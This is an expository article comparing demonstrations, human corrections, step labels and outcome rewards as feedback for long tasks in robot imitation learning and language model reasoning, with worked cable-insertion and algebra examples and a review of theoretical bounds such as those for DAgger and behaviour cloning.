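# Correcting intermediate steps: human intervention and process supervision in robot learning and language model reasoning

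## Four kinds of feedback on a long task

Many tasks for robots and language models require a long series of decisions. A robot arm needs hundreds of movement commands to plug in a cable, and a language model solving an equation writes several lines before it reaches an answer. The people who train these systems can check only the final result, or they can grade or correct the work in progress. Grading and correcting work in progress usually takes more human effort, and researchers in both fields have studied how much it helps.

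In robotics, this work is called interactive imitation learning, in which a teacher watches the robot's attempts and gives feedback on them. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) traces a broad family of these methods to DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and colleagues published in 2011. For language models, the systematic comparison began in 2022, when *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues) compared training on individual reasoning steps with training on final answers alone.

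### Policies, rollouts and horizons

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a learner uses to choose its next action or piece of text. Its input is the current situation, which for a robot means camera images and joint positions and for a language model means the problem and the lines written so far. In each step, the policy outputs an action and the situation changes. A rollout is one attempt at the task by the current policy, from start to finish. A trajectory is the record of a rollout, and the horizon is the number of steps in the task. These terms come from the theory of sequential decisions, and Uesato and colleagues applied them to text by treating each line of a solution as one action. A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its answer.

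Long tasks are hard to learn, first because successes are rare. If every step must go right and the policy gets each one right 99% of the time, a four-step task succeeds 96% of the time, but a 300-step task succeeds only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Many slips in real tasks don't cause failure, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but a weak policy can still make many attempts without one success to learn from. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) train real robot arms on assembly jobs in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the number of attempts a learner needs rises with the horizon and with the range of situations and actions, until training on a physical robot becomes impractical.

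Even when a result arrives, the learner must work out which steps caused the success or failure, a problem called credit assignment. If an attempt fails after 300 steps, any of them could have contributed.

Learners that copy an expert face a separate difficulty, compounding error. In behaviour cloning, a learner trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's actions, with no further contact with the expert. The expert rarely makes bad mistakes, so the recordings hold few examples of how to recover from them. A small slip takes the learner into a situation the recordings do not cover, where its predictions are worse, and the next slip is larger. Celemin and colleagues use the term covariate shift for the underlying mismatch between the situations the learner meets and those it trained on.

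### A cable and an equation

Two small examples can illustrate all four kinds of feedback. The first is a cable task, based on one in *Event2Reward* (2026), in which an arm has 300 steps to grasp an Ethernet connector lying on a table, lift it along with its cable and push it fully into a port. Suppose that at step 120 the gripper closes on the connector at a slight angle. Nothing looks wrong until step 200, when the tilted plug jams against the rim of the port. The arm keeps pushing until the 300 steps run out.

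The algebra problem is to find a number such that subtracting 3 from it, doubling the result, and subtracting that from 10 leaves 4. A language model writes four lines of working.

1. 10 − 2(x − 3) = 4
2. 10 − 2x − 6 = 4
3. 4 − 2x = 4
4. x = 0

Line 2 has a sign error, since −2 times −3 is +6. Lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from line 2, but the answer is still wrong, because the number is 6. Unlike the jammed plug, which is unfamiliar to a policy that has seen only clean insertions, the wrong equation in line 2 looks like any other equation, and the model solves it correctly.

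### What each kind of feedback records

A **demonstration** is a complete performance of the task by an expert, recorded for the learner to copy. For the cable, a person uses a hand controller to steer the arm through the whole insertion without a jam, and the software saves each step as a pair of the situation and the person's action. For the equation, the demonstration is a worked solution that reaches x = 6 without a sign error.

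A **correction** is what an expert does or writes in place of the learner's own step, starting from a situation that the learner's own actions led to. Taking over is called an intervention. At step 200 the operator takes the controller, backs the plug off the rim, straightens it and pushes it in. This might take 40 steps, which gives 40 pairs of situation and action, starting from the jam. In the system that Luo and colleagues built, the operator's command replaces the policy's command on the robot, and the software saves the takeover with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. It saves the policy's own steps only with the robot's experience.

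In the equation example, the expert replaces line 2 with 10 − 2x + 6 = 4. This gives one pair, in which the situation is the problem and line 1, and the action is the new line. The model then continues from a correct equation and can reach 16 − 2x = 4 and x = 6.

The takeover comes at step 200, 80 steps after the crooked grip. A policy that copies only the 40 steps of the takeover learns to escape a jam but isn't taught to grip straight. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, note this weakness in HG-DAgger, which trains only on the stretches where the expert has control, so the policy learns how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them.

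A **step label** marks one step as right, wrong or neutral, without giving a replacement. Labelling conventions differ. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake and counted every line from there on as incorrect, so the four lines of algebra would be labelled correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used positive, negative and neutral labels, with neutral for ambiguous lines, such as a valid line that is a poor idea. They supervised a solution only up to its first mistake, so line 1 would get a positive label, line 2 a negative one, and lines 3 and 4 none.

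Under either convention, the annotator does not write the correction, "+6". The learner is told where the error is and has to find the fix by trial and error. The annotator may have known what was wrong, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that process supervision keeps only the score and not the explanation in words. For the cable, step labels would rate each of the 300 commands, and the first bad rating would be at step 120 if the judge noticed the angle of the grip.

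An **outcome reward** is one judgement of the final result. The cable rollout gets a 0 because the plug is not in the port, and the algebra gets a 0 because x is not 0.

Training on judgements of the individual steps is process supervision, and training on a judgement of the final result alone is outcome supervision. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, write the two data sets side by side. With s for a situation, a for an action and r for the reward on a step, process supervision gives

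(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …)

and outcome supervision gives

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, R)

where R is the sum of the r's. That last assumption makes the mathematics tractable, and it fits some cases badly if the r's are judgements of correctness. Suppose the model had followed its faulty line 2 with a second sign slip and written 16 − 2x = 4 in line 3. The two errors cancel, line 4 reads x = 6, and an answer checker awards full marks to a solution with two wrong lines.

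Either sort of judgement can train a reward model, a second network that predicts the grade and can score new work without a person. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores the whole solution by whether its final answer is right. Lightman and colleagues rank complete solutions by the estimated probability that every step is correct, which they calculate by multiplying the probabilities their process reward model assigns to the steps. A very low probability for line 2 alone therefore gives the whole solution a low score.

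Outcome checks can also produce step scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that stops a solution partway, has a model write many continuations from that point, and records the fraction that reach the known answer. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from line 1 end in x = 6, giving it a value of 0.75. Only 1 of 8 continuations from the faulty line 2 does, the one in which the model corrects the error, so line 2 has a value of 0.125. The difference, −0.625, estimates the advantage of line 2, which is how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation. A correct line 2 with a value of 0.875 would have an advantage of +0.125.

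These labels apply only to the text the model wrote. They don't measure faithfulness, which is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A solution with four correct lines can still be unfaithful.

### What each kind costs

Outcome checks take little effort in mathematics, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, but they are harder in robotics. Luo and colleagues train an image classifier to recognise success from about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which an operator can collect in around five minutes. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate. Other groups still rely on people. In *eRLT* (2026), the researchers judged USB and ribbon-cable insertions themselves. In *CIDER* (2026), people helped the success classifier and also reset the scene between attempts.

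Corrections occupy a person who can do the task for as long as the robot practises. People often measure this effort by the intervention rate, which *ReF-HIL* (2026) defines as the share of steps in an episode that the human controls, averaged over episodes. The rate understates the effort, since the operator also has to watch the remaining steps. According to Welte and Rayyes, people who judge single steps need less skill because they only have to recognise good performance. They do need patience, though, because there can be many steps to judge. Lightman and colleagues released a data set with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Uesato and colleagues kept 9,856 step labels after discarding about a fifth of their annotations because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous.

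All four kinds of feedback change later rollouts by way of training. The fifth column of the table concerns the rollout under way.

| Feedback | Who supplies it | When | What the learner gets | Does it change where the learner goes next? | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An expert at the task | Usually before the learner practises | A full sequence of good actions | No, the expert is acting | 20–30 full performances per task for Luo and colleagues |
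| Correction | An expert, watching | During the rollout | A better action for a situation the learner reached | Yes, at once | Constant attention, for 1 to 2.5 hours on most of the tasks of Luo and colleagues |
| Step label | Anyone able to judge a step, or a model | Usually after the rollout | A grade for each step, with no replacement | No, unless a reward model picks among candidate steps as the rollout proceeds | One judgement per step, up to the first mistake in some schemes |
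| Outcome reward | A judge, a classifier or an answer checker | At the end | One grade for the whole attempt | No, the attempt is over | Almost none in mathematics; minutes of set-up, plus resets, for a robot |

A correction can also be used as a grade. Welte and Rayyes describe methods that discard what the person did during a takeover and keep only the fact that it happened. The policy then learns to make interventions rare. Each intervention serves as a negative step label, and a clumsy expert does less harm because the policy doesn't copy the expert's movements.

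### What counts as a step, and who the teacher is

"Step" means different things in the two fields. For a robot it is usually one control command, which lasts roughly a tenth of a second and means little on its own to a person watching. In a text model's solution it is a line that a reader can check. The solutions that Uesato and colleagues labelled averaged about six lines, compared with the cable's 300 commands. Roboticists also use larger units. Luo and colleagues split the assembly of a computer motherboard into four sub-tasks, each with its own policy. Counted in sub-tasks, the horizon is as short as the equation's. Steps in text can vary in size too. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that cuts reasoning into finer or coarser steps according to the model's confidence.

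A program can also rewind text, deleting lines 2 to 4 and restarting from line 1 a thousand times, which makes labels from continuations easy to produce. A robot cannot restart this way. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026), a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the arm somewhere its plan cannot continue from. Someone then has to put the cable back on the table.

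The teacher can be a program instead of a person. Celemin and colleagues allow it to be a slow but accurate planner. The expert in DAgger was usually an algorithm, because the method requires the right action for every situation the learner visits, which is more than a human could supply on a robot. For language models, Lightman and colleagues used a large reward model to label data for smaller ones, which let them run comparisons that would have been too expensive with human labels.

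How well a language model can replace a human judge depends on the kind of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), where a step is a search, a piece of reasoning or an answer, a language model's labels matched the researchers' own on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 trajectories. In a second audit, by a stronger model, agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for pieces of reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from guessing. For pieces of reasoning, the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything new and useful.

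## Proofs about correction: how small errors build up

Since 2010, researchers have tried to prove how much performance behaviour cloning loses to compounding errors as tasks get longer, and how much of that loss an expert can prevent by correcting the learner. The early proofs strongly supported corrections in general, but later ones weakened the case for some tasks and strengthened it for others.

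### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert on 1% of steps in the situations the expert encounters, and the task has 100 steps. If a mistake did not affect later steps, the policy would make one mistake per attempt on average. But if the first mistake takes the policy into a situation its training did not cover, and it gets every later step wrong, the average is much higher. The chance of no mistakes in the first t steps is 0.99ᵗ, so the chance that step t is wrong is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these chances over all 100 steps gives an average of about 37 wrong steps.

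The effect of task length is clearer at a smaller error rate. At 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it that can go wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which appeared at a conference the following year, state the general bound. Let T be the horizon, ε the error rate in the expert's situations, and J the expected total cost of an attempt in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

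J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

In the example, T²ε is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total loss over a 100-step attempt cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound describes the worst case, but in some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the learner make its mistakes and asks the expert about them.

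1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy attempts the task and reaches whatever situations its own actions lead to.
3. For every situation in those rollouts, the expert gives the action it would have taken there.
4. The new pairs of situation and expert action join all the earlier data.
5. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

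After a set number of rounds, the researchers keep the policy that performs best in validation. They can also let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant situations.

In the cable task, the expert would supply a command for each of the 100 steps the arm spends pushing against the rim, and for the crooked grip at step 120, which a takeover at the jam misses. These commands are corrections, but nobody intervenes, so the arm carries on with its mistake.

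The bound for DAgger is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that a single policy can achieve across the situations that the learner's successive policies reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. To derive the main term, Ross and colleagues compare attempts in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Giving the learner one more step changes the action with probability ε on average, and each change adds at most u to the total cost. After T such extensions the learner does the whole task, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

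With a 1% error rate, 100 steps and u = 5, the bound is 5 plus the constant, and doubling the horizon only doubles the 5. But u depends on the task. The operator needed 40 steps to undo the jam, so if every step before recovery adds 1 to the total loss, u for the cable task is at least about 40. If the connector can fall where the arm cannot reach it, u is as large as the number of steps left in the task, and the bound is again quadratic in the horizon.

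The proof also relies on retraining on all the data collected so far. This makes DAgger a case of "follow the leader", an online learning method that in each round picks the option that would have done best over all previous rounds. For suitable loss functions, the average loss of follow the leader approaches that of the best fixed choice. At least one of the policies DAgger trains must therefore do nearly that well in the situations its own actions lead to.

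Gao and colleagues caution that such bounds require a low error to be achievable in the visited situations and do not guarantee performance with limited data. Ross and colleagues give a version for finite samples, but it requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 250,000 for u = 5 and T = 100, before constants.

In experiments with DAgger, 20 rounds were enough to show a large effect. In one task, the policy steered a kart in a video game on a track floating in space, and a human expert labelled the game images. The cloned policy did not improve with more demonstrations because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further back and so never had to get free.

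### A better analysis of copying

The quadratic bound takes the 1% error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how well a cloned policy performs after training on n demonstrations. They studied training with logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models. The loss is log(1/p) when the policy gives probability p to the expert's action.

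Let R be the largest total reward possible in one attempt and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose among. The older analysis limits the learner's shortfall from the expert to roughly RT·log|Π|/n. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove a limit of roughly R·log|Π|/n, without the factor T. If the task gives a single reward of up to 1 at the end, R is 1 and the limit doesn't depend on the horizon. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the limit grows linearly with T, as it does for DAgger.

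The worked example helps explain why. A policy that errs independently on 1% of steps disagrees with the expert somewhere in 63% of 100-step demonstrations, and its chance of matching ten full demonstrations is about 1 in 23,000. So if the learner can choose a policy that matches the expert exactly, ten demonstrations are nearly always enough to rule out the flawed one. Longer demonstrations give a policy more chances to err, but they also provide more evidence against bad policies.

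The formal proof uses the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once during an attempt. They take the same actions until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. Moving from the expert's situations to the learner's therefore no longer adds the extra factor of T.

Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can do better in general, even if repairing any single mistake adds a loss of at most 1. Their proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, so that a longer task does not give it more to learn. If the best available policy still errs on 1% of steps, the old penalty can return, depending on how one measures the mismatch between that policy and the expert.

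They tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The shortfall hardly changed with horizon in the walking task and fell slightly in the game. It rose with horizon in a text task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute this rise to the expert, which needed a more complex network to handle longer strings.

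Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which interaction still helps a lot. In one, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second step can repair any choice. DAgger learns the repair and ignores the pattern, while a cloned policy has to learn the pattern. In another, the expert reveals the value of every action in each situation the learner reaches. This can help far more than naming the best action, but only if the learner chooses which situations to visit. Foster and colleagues call some of these constructions contrived, and they expect interaction to help in practice for reasons that current theory does not capture.

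### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements makes sense for words or buttons, but motor commands vary continuously. If the expert turns a joint by 0.30 radians and the learner turns it by 0.31, that counts as a disagreement, and nearly every step will have one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for a simple class of smooth functions, a learner with n exact examples can reduce the size of its error to about 1/n, while its rate of disagreement stays at 100% in the worst case. Guarantees based on exact matches are then useless, and the outcome depends on whether small errors grow.

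Small errors can grow exponentially even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some of these systems multiply a simple policy's error by at least 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling. A simple policy here is one whose action varies smoothly with the current situation, apart from random noise that does not depend on the situation. If the system is unstable without control, the factor is 2ᵀ, and it applies to every method that learns from the expert's demonstrations alone, including methods that use memory or know the reward. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 grows to 1 in about 95 steps at the slower rate and in 7 at the faster one.

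The proof for stable systems uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The demonstrations cover only one direction of movement, and the learner copies the expert's response there. In the other direction, the learner has to guess a response, a. With one choice of the paper's parameters, each step multiplies a small error in that direction by 1.2 + a in one system and by −0.95 + a in the other. Errors shrink only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be between −2.2 and −0.2 in the first system and between −0.05 and 1.95 in the second. No value satisfies both, so any guess makes errors grow in at least one of the two systems.

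A single correction from the expert would distinguish the two systems. At a point slightly off course in the direction the demonstrations don't cover, the expert responds with a = −1.2 in one system and a = 0.95 in the other, and each response cancels the error in its own system. More demonstrations of the same kind would never include this response. The learner's test scores would not reveal the problem either. In a simulation built on this construction, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its performance on the task got worse, and random commands did better than any of the learned policies.

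### Chunks of actions and deliberate noise

Engineers already had partial remedies. Many robot policies, for example, predict a chunk of several actions from one observation and carry them out before taking another. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking can remove the exponential growth in error if the system is stable without control. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to its own errors, so the system's natural stability has time to shrink them. With long enough chunks, the error over a whole attempt is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

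The robot must carry out the chunk to get this protection, and predicting ten actions but replanning after the first does not provide it. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because they take target positions as commands and use a fast low-level controller to move to each target, which makes the combined system stable.

Two later papers raise doubts about this account. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a bound for smooth, deterministic systems of order (k + 1)^(T/k) for chunks of k actions, compared with 2ᵀ for single actions. With T = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰, but the bound is still exponential in the horizon T. A policy that chooses an action at every step, but from an old observation, gets the same reduction, so making fewer decisions cannot be the whole explanation. *Measuring the Stability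 Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) argues that theorists assume the stability constants without measuring them and apply one value everywhere. The effect of an error may depend on where it happens. For example, a plug that is a millimetre off course is harmless in free air but jams at the rim of the port.

For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the expert's commands during demonstrations, but record the commands the expert intended. The data then include the expert's responses to being slightly off course. Some demonstrations must stay free of noise, because the disturbed ones drift away from the path the learner should follow. On a simulated running robot, this method did about as well as more elaborate ones that return to the expert repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than this method, in part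 because its early policies performed badly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require repeated interaction with an expert. The expert still has to act from situations it did not choose, as in a correction, but these situations come from random noise rather than from the learner's mistakes. The proof covers only small departures in systems that respond smoothly, which excludes abrupt changes such as a plug hitting a rim.

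### Text and motor control

Given these results, corrections should add more to demonstrations in motor control than in text. The exponential lower bounds require continuous actions and a learner without knowledge of how the system will respond. Ordinary text generation meets neither condition. A language model picks each token from a finite list, a kind of choice that logarithmic loss suits, and the effect of each choice is known in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the next situation as the text so far with the new token added.

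Some robot models also output tokens, but their task still differs from writing. Each token stands for a range of motor commands, which introduces rounding error. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense. Without such conditions, rounding errors can build up like other errors.

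Experiments by Ross and colleagues gave an early hint of the same contrast. Besides the games, they tried DAgger on reading handwritten words one character at a time, with each guess feeding into the next. Accuracy was 83.6% when the policy trained with the previous character always correct, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was small, and they note that the learner's own guesses made up only a small part of its input.

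The prediction is tentative for several reasons. People do not always write the same next line, and Foster and colleagues prove a slower rate for an expert that varies its choices at random, with the shortfall shrinking as 1/√n. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations required can again grow with T², though interaction does not help in general there either. A model may also be unable to represent how an expert writes, which breaks a main condition of the proof. A language model that uses tools cannot reliably predict what a web page or program will return, so its situation is closer to the robot's. Researchers have applied DAgger to such agents.

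The prediction compares corrections with demonstrations only. It has no bearing on whether a correction is worth more than a step label.

### What the proofs assume about the expert

The proofs treat DAgger's expert as a fixed rule that answers every request without delay or fatigue. For the kart, 20 rounds required roughly 20,000 steering labels, or a little over an hour of driving at five labels a second. The *Mario* expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state.

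The theory also treats the expert's answer as right by definition. The bounds limit how much worse the learner is than the expert, so a learner can satisfy them while copying the expert's bad habits. If an expert gives two different answers in the same situation, a policy with one fixed response cannot match both, and ε stays high. DAgger's bound is useful only if the expert can also recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss.

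People find these conditions hard to meet, and studies show that operators often react late and make mistakes of their own. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how constantly switching control between the policy and the expert makes the robot oscillate and makes it hard for the expert to give good corrections. HG-DAgger avoids this by letting the person decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

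But long takeovers move the data away from the situations that the learner would reach alone. Ross and colleagues' bound on this difference is informative only when β, the probability that the expert controls each step, is below 1/T, where T is the number of steps. For the cable's 300 steps, the limit is a third of 1%. An operator who takes over for 40 of those steps controls 13% of the attempt, so DAgger's guarantee would apply only if takeovers became rare as training went on.

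## Proofs about grading: when the final result is enough

A learner can get information about intermediate steps from a demonstration, such as a worked solution that shows the correct intermediate values, or from process supervision, which grades each step the learner took itself. Proofs show that seeing the correct intermediate values can make an otherwise infeasible task easy. They also show that grading each step often adds little to grading the whole attempt, although there are important exceptions.

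### Finding the parity of hidden bits

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) shows how much correct intermediate values can help. The learner receives a string of d bits and must predict the parity of half of them, without knowing which half. The parity is odd if that half contains an odd number of 1s and even otherwise.

Take eight bits, with the hidden set in positions 2, 3, 5 and 8. In the input 11011011 these positions hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is odd. Without intermediate labels, the training example is

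11011011 → odd

Wies and colleagues add the partial parities, first for neighbouring pairs of hidden bits, then for pairs of pairs, and so on up to the full set. Here positions 2 and 3 give odd, positions 5 and 8 give even, and all four give odd:

11011011 → odd, even, odd

There are 70 subsets of four among eight bits, 184,756 subsets of ten among 20, and about 601 million subsets of 16 among 32. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, normally avoids testing candidates one by one because a nearly right guess scores better than a bad one, but this isn't true for parity. The guess "2, 3, 5 and 7" has three of the four positions right, yet it gives the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right. With the partial parities, each of the first labels depends on only two bits, and 20 bits contain only 190 pairs. Each later label depends on two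 earlier ones.

Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network can learn the task with labels in a number of gradient updates that grows polynomially with d. Without labels, the network's error very probably stays close to 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

At test time the network must build on its own partial parities, which may be wrong. The error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the labels' separate error rates, each measured when the earlier values are correct. If each of the three labels is wrong on 1% of inputs, the final answer is wrong on at most 3%. This bound grows linearly with the number of steps, while the bound for behaviour cloning grows quadratically, because only the final answer is graded and it counts as one error however many steps go wrong.

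They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) supports this contrast in theory, giving transformers a much better learning bound for the parity of all the input bits with intermediate steps than without them.

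The impossibility half of the result covers full gradient descent, but Wies and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parities from a specially built starting point. A program designed for parities can find the subset by solving linear equations. Wies and colleagues also prove that a network trained on the output of every logic gate in a suitable circuit can efficiently learn any function computable in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from final answers alone. But whoever writes the intermediate labels must already know how to do the task, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a handful of labels would be enough.

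In the parity task, a grade gives the learner as much information as a correction because each step has only two possible values. If the learner writes "odd" and the grade is "wrong", the right value must be "even". A wrong line of algebra, however, can have many possible replacements. If 50 next lines look plausible and one is right, a learner that tries them in random order and gets only right-or-wrong grades needs 25.5 tries on average to find it, while a correction supplies it immediately.

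### How much a worked trace tells the learner

The parity result is about the number of gradient updates, which measures computation, rather than the number of training examples. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how many fewer examples a learner needs when it sees a reasoning trace along with each answer.

Their measure concerns the candidate rules that the learner should reject, which are those whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Let P be the chance that such a candidate produces both the same trace and the same answer as the true rule on a random input. The CoT information, I(ε), is the smallest value of −log P among these bad candidates. It describes the candidate that is hardest to catch. With N candidates and a permitted failure probability of δ, a learner that keeps any rule consistent with all its examples needs at most

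(log N + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples. The hardest candidate survives one example with probability e^(−I) and m examples with probability e^(−mI), and the formula makes m large enough to eliminate all the bad candidates together. Without traces, ε takes the place of I(ε).

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and the one hardest to rule out gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs but a different trace from the correct one on half of them. For 95% confidence, the formula gives about 990 examples with answers alone and 15 with traces. A trace unrelated to how the answer arises saves no examples, while one that spells out the whole rule makes a single example sufficient. In simulations with simple state machines, where the trace listed the states the machine passed through, the savings closely matched the predictions of Altabaa and colleagues.

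For parity on 20 bits, the formula gives 22 examples with or without the partial parities. Any two different subsets disagree on half of all inputs, so final answers alone eliminate wrong candidates quickly. If a wrong subset differs from the right one in a single neighbouring position, its partial parities are wrong only when its final answer is also wrong, so they add nothing. The examples are enough to identify the subset either way, and the partial parities help only with the computation needed to find it.

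Other results limit how many examples a trace can save. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies a fixed rule that generates one binary token at each of T steps. If the learner sees the whole chain, the number of examples it needs does not depend on T. With only the last token, that number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in T, depending on the set of possible rules. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) derives a gap of order T/log T, or about 6.7 for a 20-step chain, ignoring constants.

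*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, learning to error ε from final answers alone requires at most about 40T/ε times as many examples as learning to error ε/24 from full chains. The proof uses a procedure that tries every possible chain for a set of prompts, trains a learner on each version, and uses new final answers to choose among the results. With ten prompts and 20 binary steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ versions, far too many for any computer to try. Traces can therefore reduce computation exponentially, though in this setting they can't do the same for the number of examples.

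Learning from traces never takes more examples than learning from answers alone if some candidate rule can reproduce both the traces and the answers. If no rule can, traces can hurt. Altabaa and colleagues describe a set of rules that includes one with perfect answers but none that can match the traces in the data. A learner that tries to match whole traces finds every rule equally bad, while a learner that ignores the traces can find the rule with perfect answers.

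### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues asked how much harder learning becomes when the grades for individual steps are missing and only their total is available.

Suppose a task has two steps. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and A and B lead to the same situation. The recorded total rewards are 0.9 for A then C, 0.5 for A then D, and 0.6 for B then C. Replacing C with D lowers the total by 0.4, and replacing A with B lowers it by 0.3, so B then D must total 0.2, although nobody has tried it. More than one set of individual rewards fits these totals. For example, A = 0.5, B = 0.2, C = 0.4 and D = 0 fit, and so do A = 0.4, B = 0.1, C = 0.5 and D = 0.1. Both sets give the same total for every sequence, and the learner needs only those totals to choose the best one.

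Jia and colleagues do the same thing at scale with least squares. From a set of candidate reward functions, they pick the one whose step rewards, added up over each recorded attempt, come closest to the recorded totals. The measure of closeness is the sum of the squared differences. They then fill in the missing step rewards on a second batch of attempts and run any learning method that expects process supervision. Their Theorem 1 bounds the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy π,

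|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ T^(3/2) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

- J(π) is the true expected total reward of the policy π, and Ĵ(π) is its expected total under the fitted step rewards.
- T is the horizon.
- C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the situations and actions that π would produce.
- N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one.
- n is the number of recorded attempts, all from one fixed policy.
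- ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The total reward lies between 0 and 1.

For a given accuracy, the number of attempts in the bound grows with T³, where T is the horizon. This growth is polynomial, but the number can still be large. Moving from a six-line solution to the 300-step cable task multiplies it by 125,000 if nothing else changes. This is an upper bound, and a learner may need far fewer attempts.

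A similar guarantee holds when a judge only picks the better of two complete attempts, but its constant grows exponentially with the range of possible totals.

### Covering steps or covering whole attempts

C in the theorem is the state-action coverage coefficient. For each situation and action, one divides the probability that π reaches that situation and takes that action by the probability that the data-collecting policy does. C is the largest of these ratios. If π grips the connector straight in 80% of attempts and the data-collecting policy did so in 10%, the ratio for that grip is 8.

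An older way to analyse totals uses trajectory coverage, a much stronger requirement that compares the probabilities of complete attempts. Suppose the recorded policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, the policy of interest always takes the first, and earlier choices do not affect the situation at later steps. The ratio at each step is 1/0.5 = 2, so C is 2, but the ratio for the complete sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million. The data can include every good step many times without including a single attempt that takes them all.

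Step coverage is enough because different attempts pass through the same situations. Suppose the fitted rewards were too high for some ways of reaching a situation and too low for others. The same range of endings would follow both kinds of beginning, so the errors could not cancel in every combination, and the fitted rewards would match the recorded totals poorly. Small errors in the totals therefore imply that the fitted rewards are nearly consistent from one frequently visited situation to the next.

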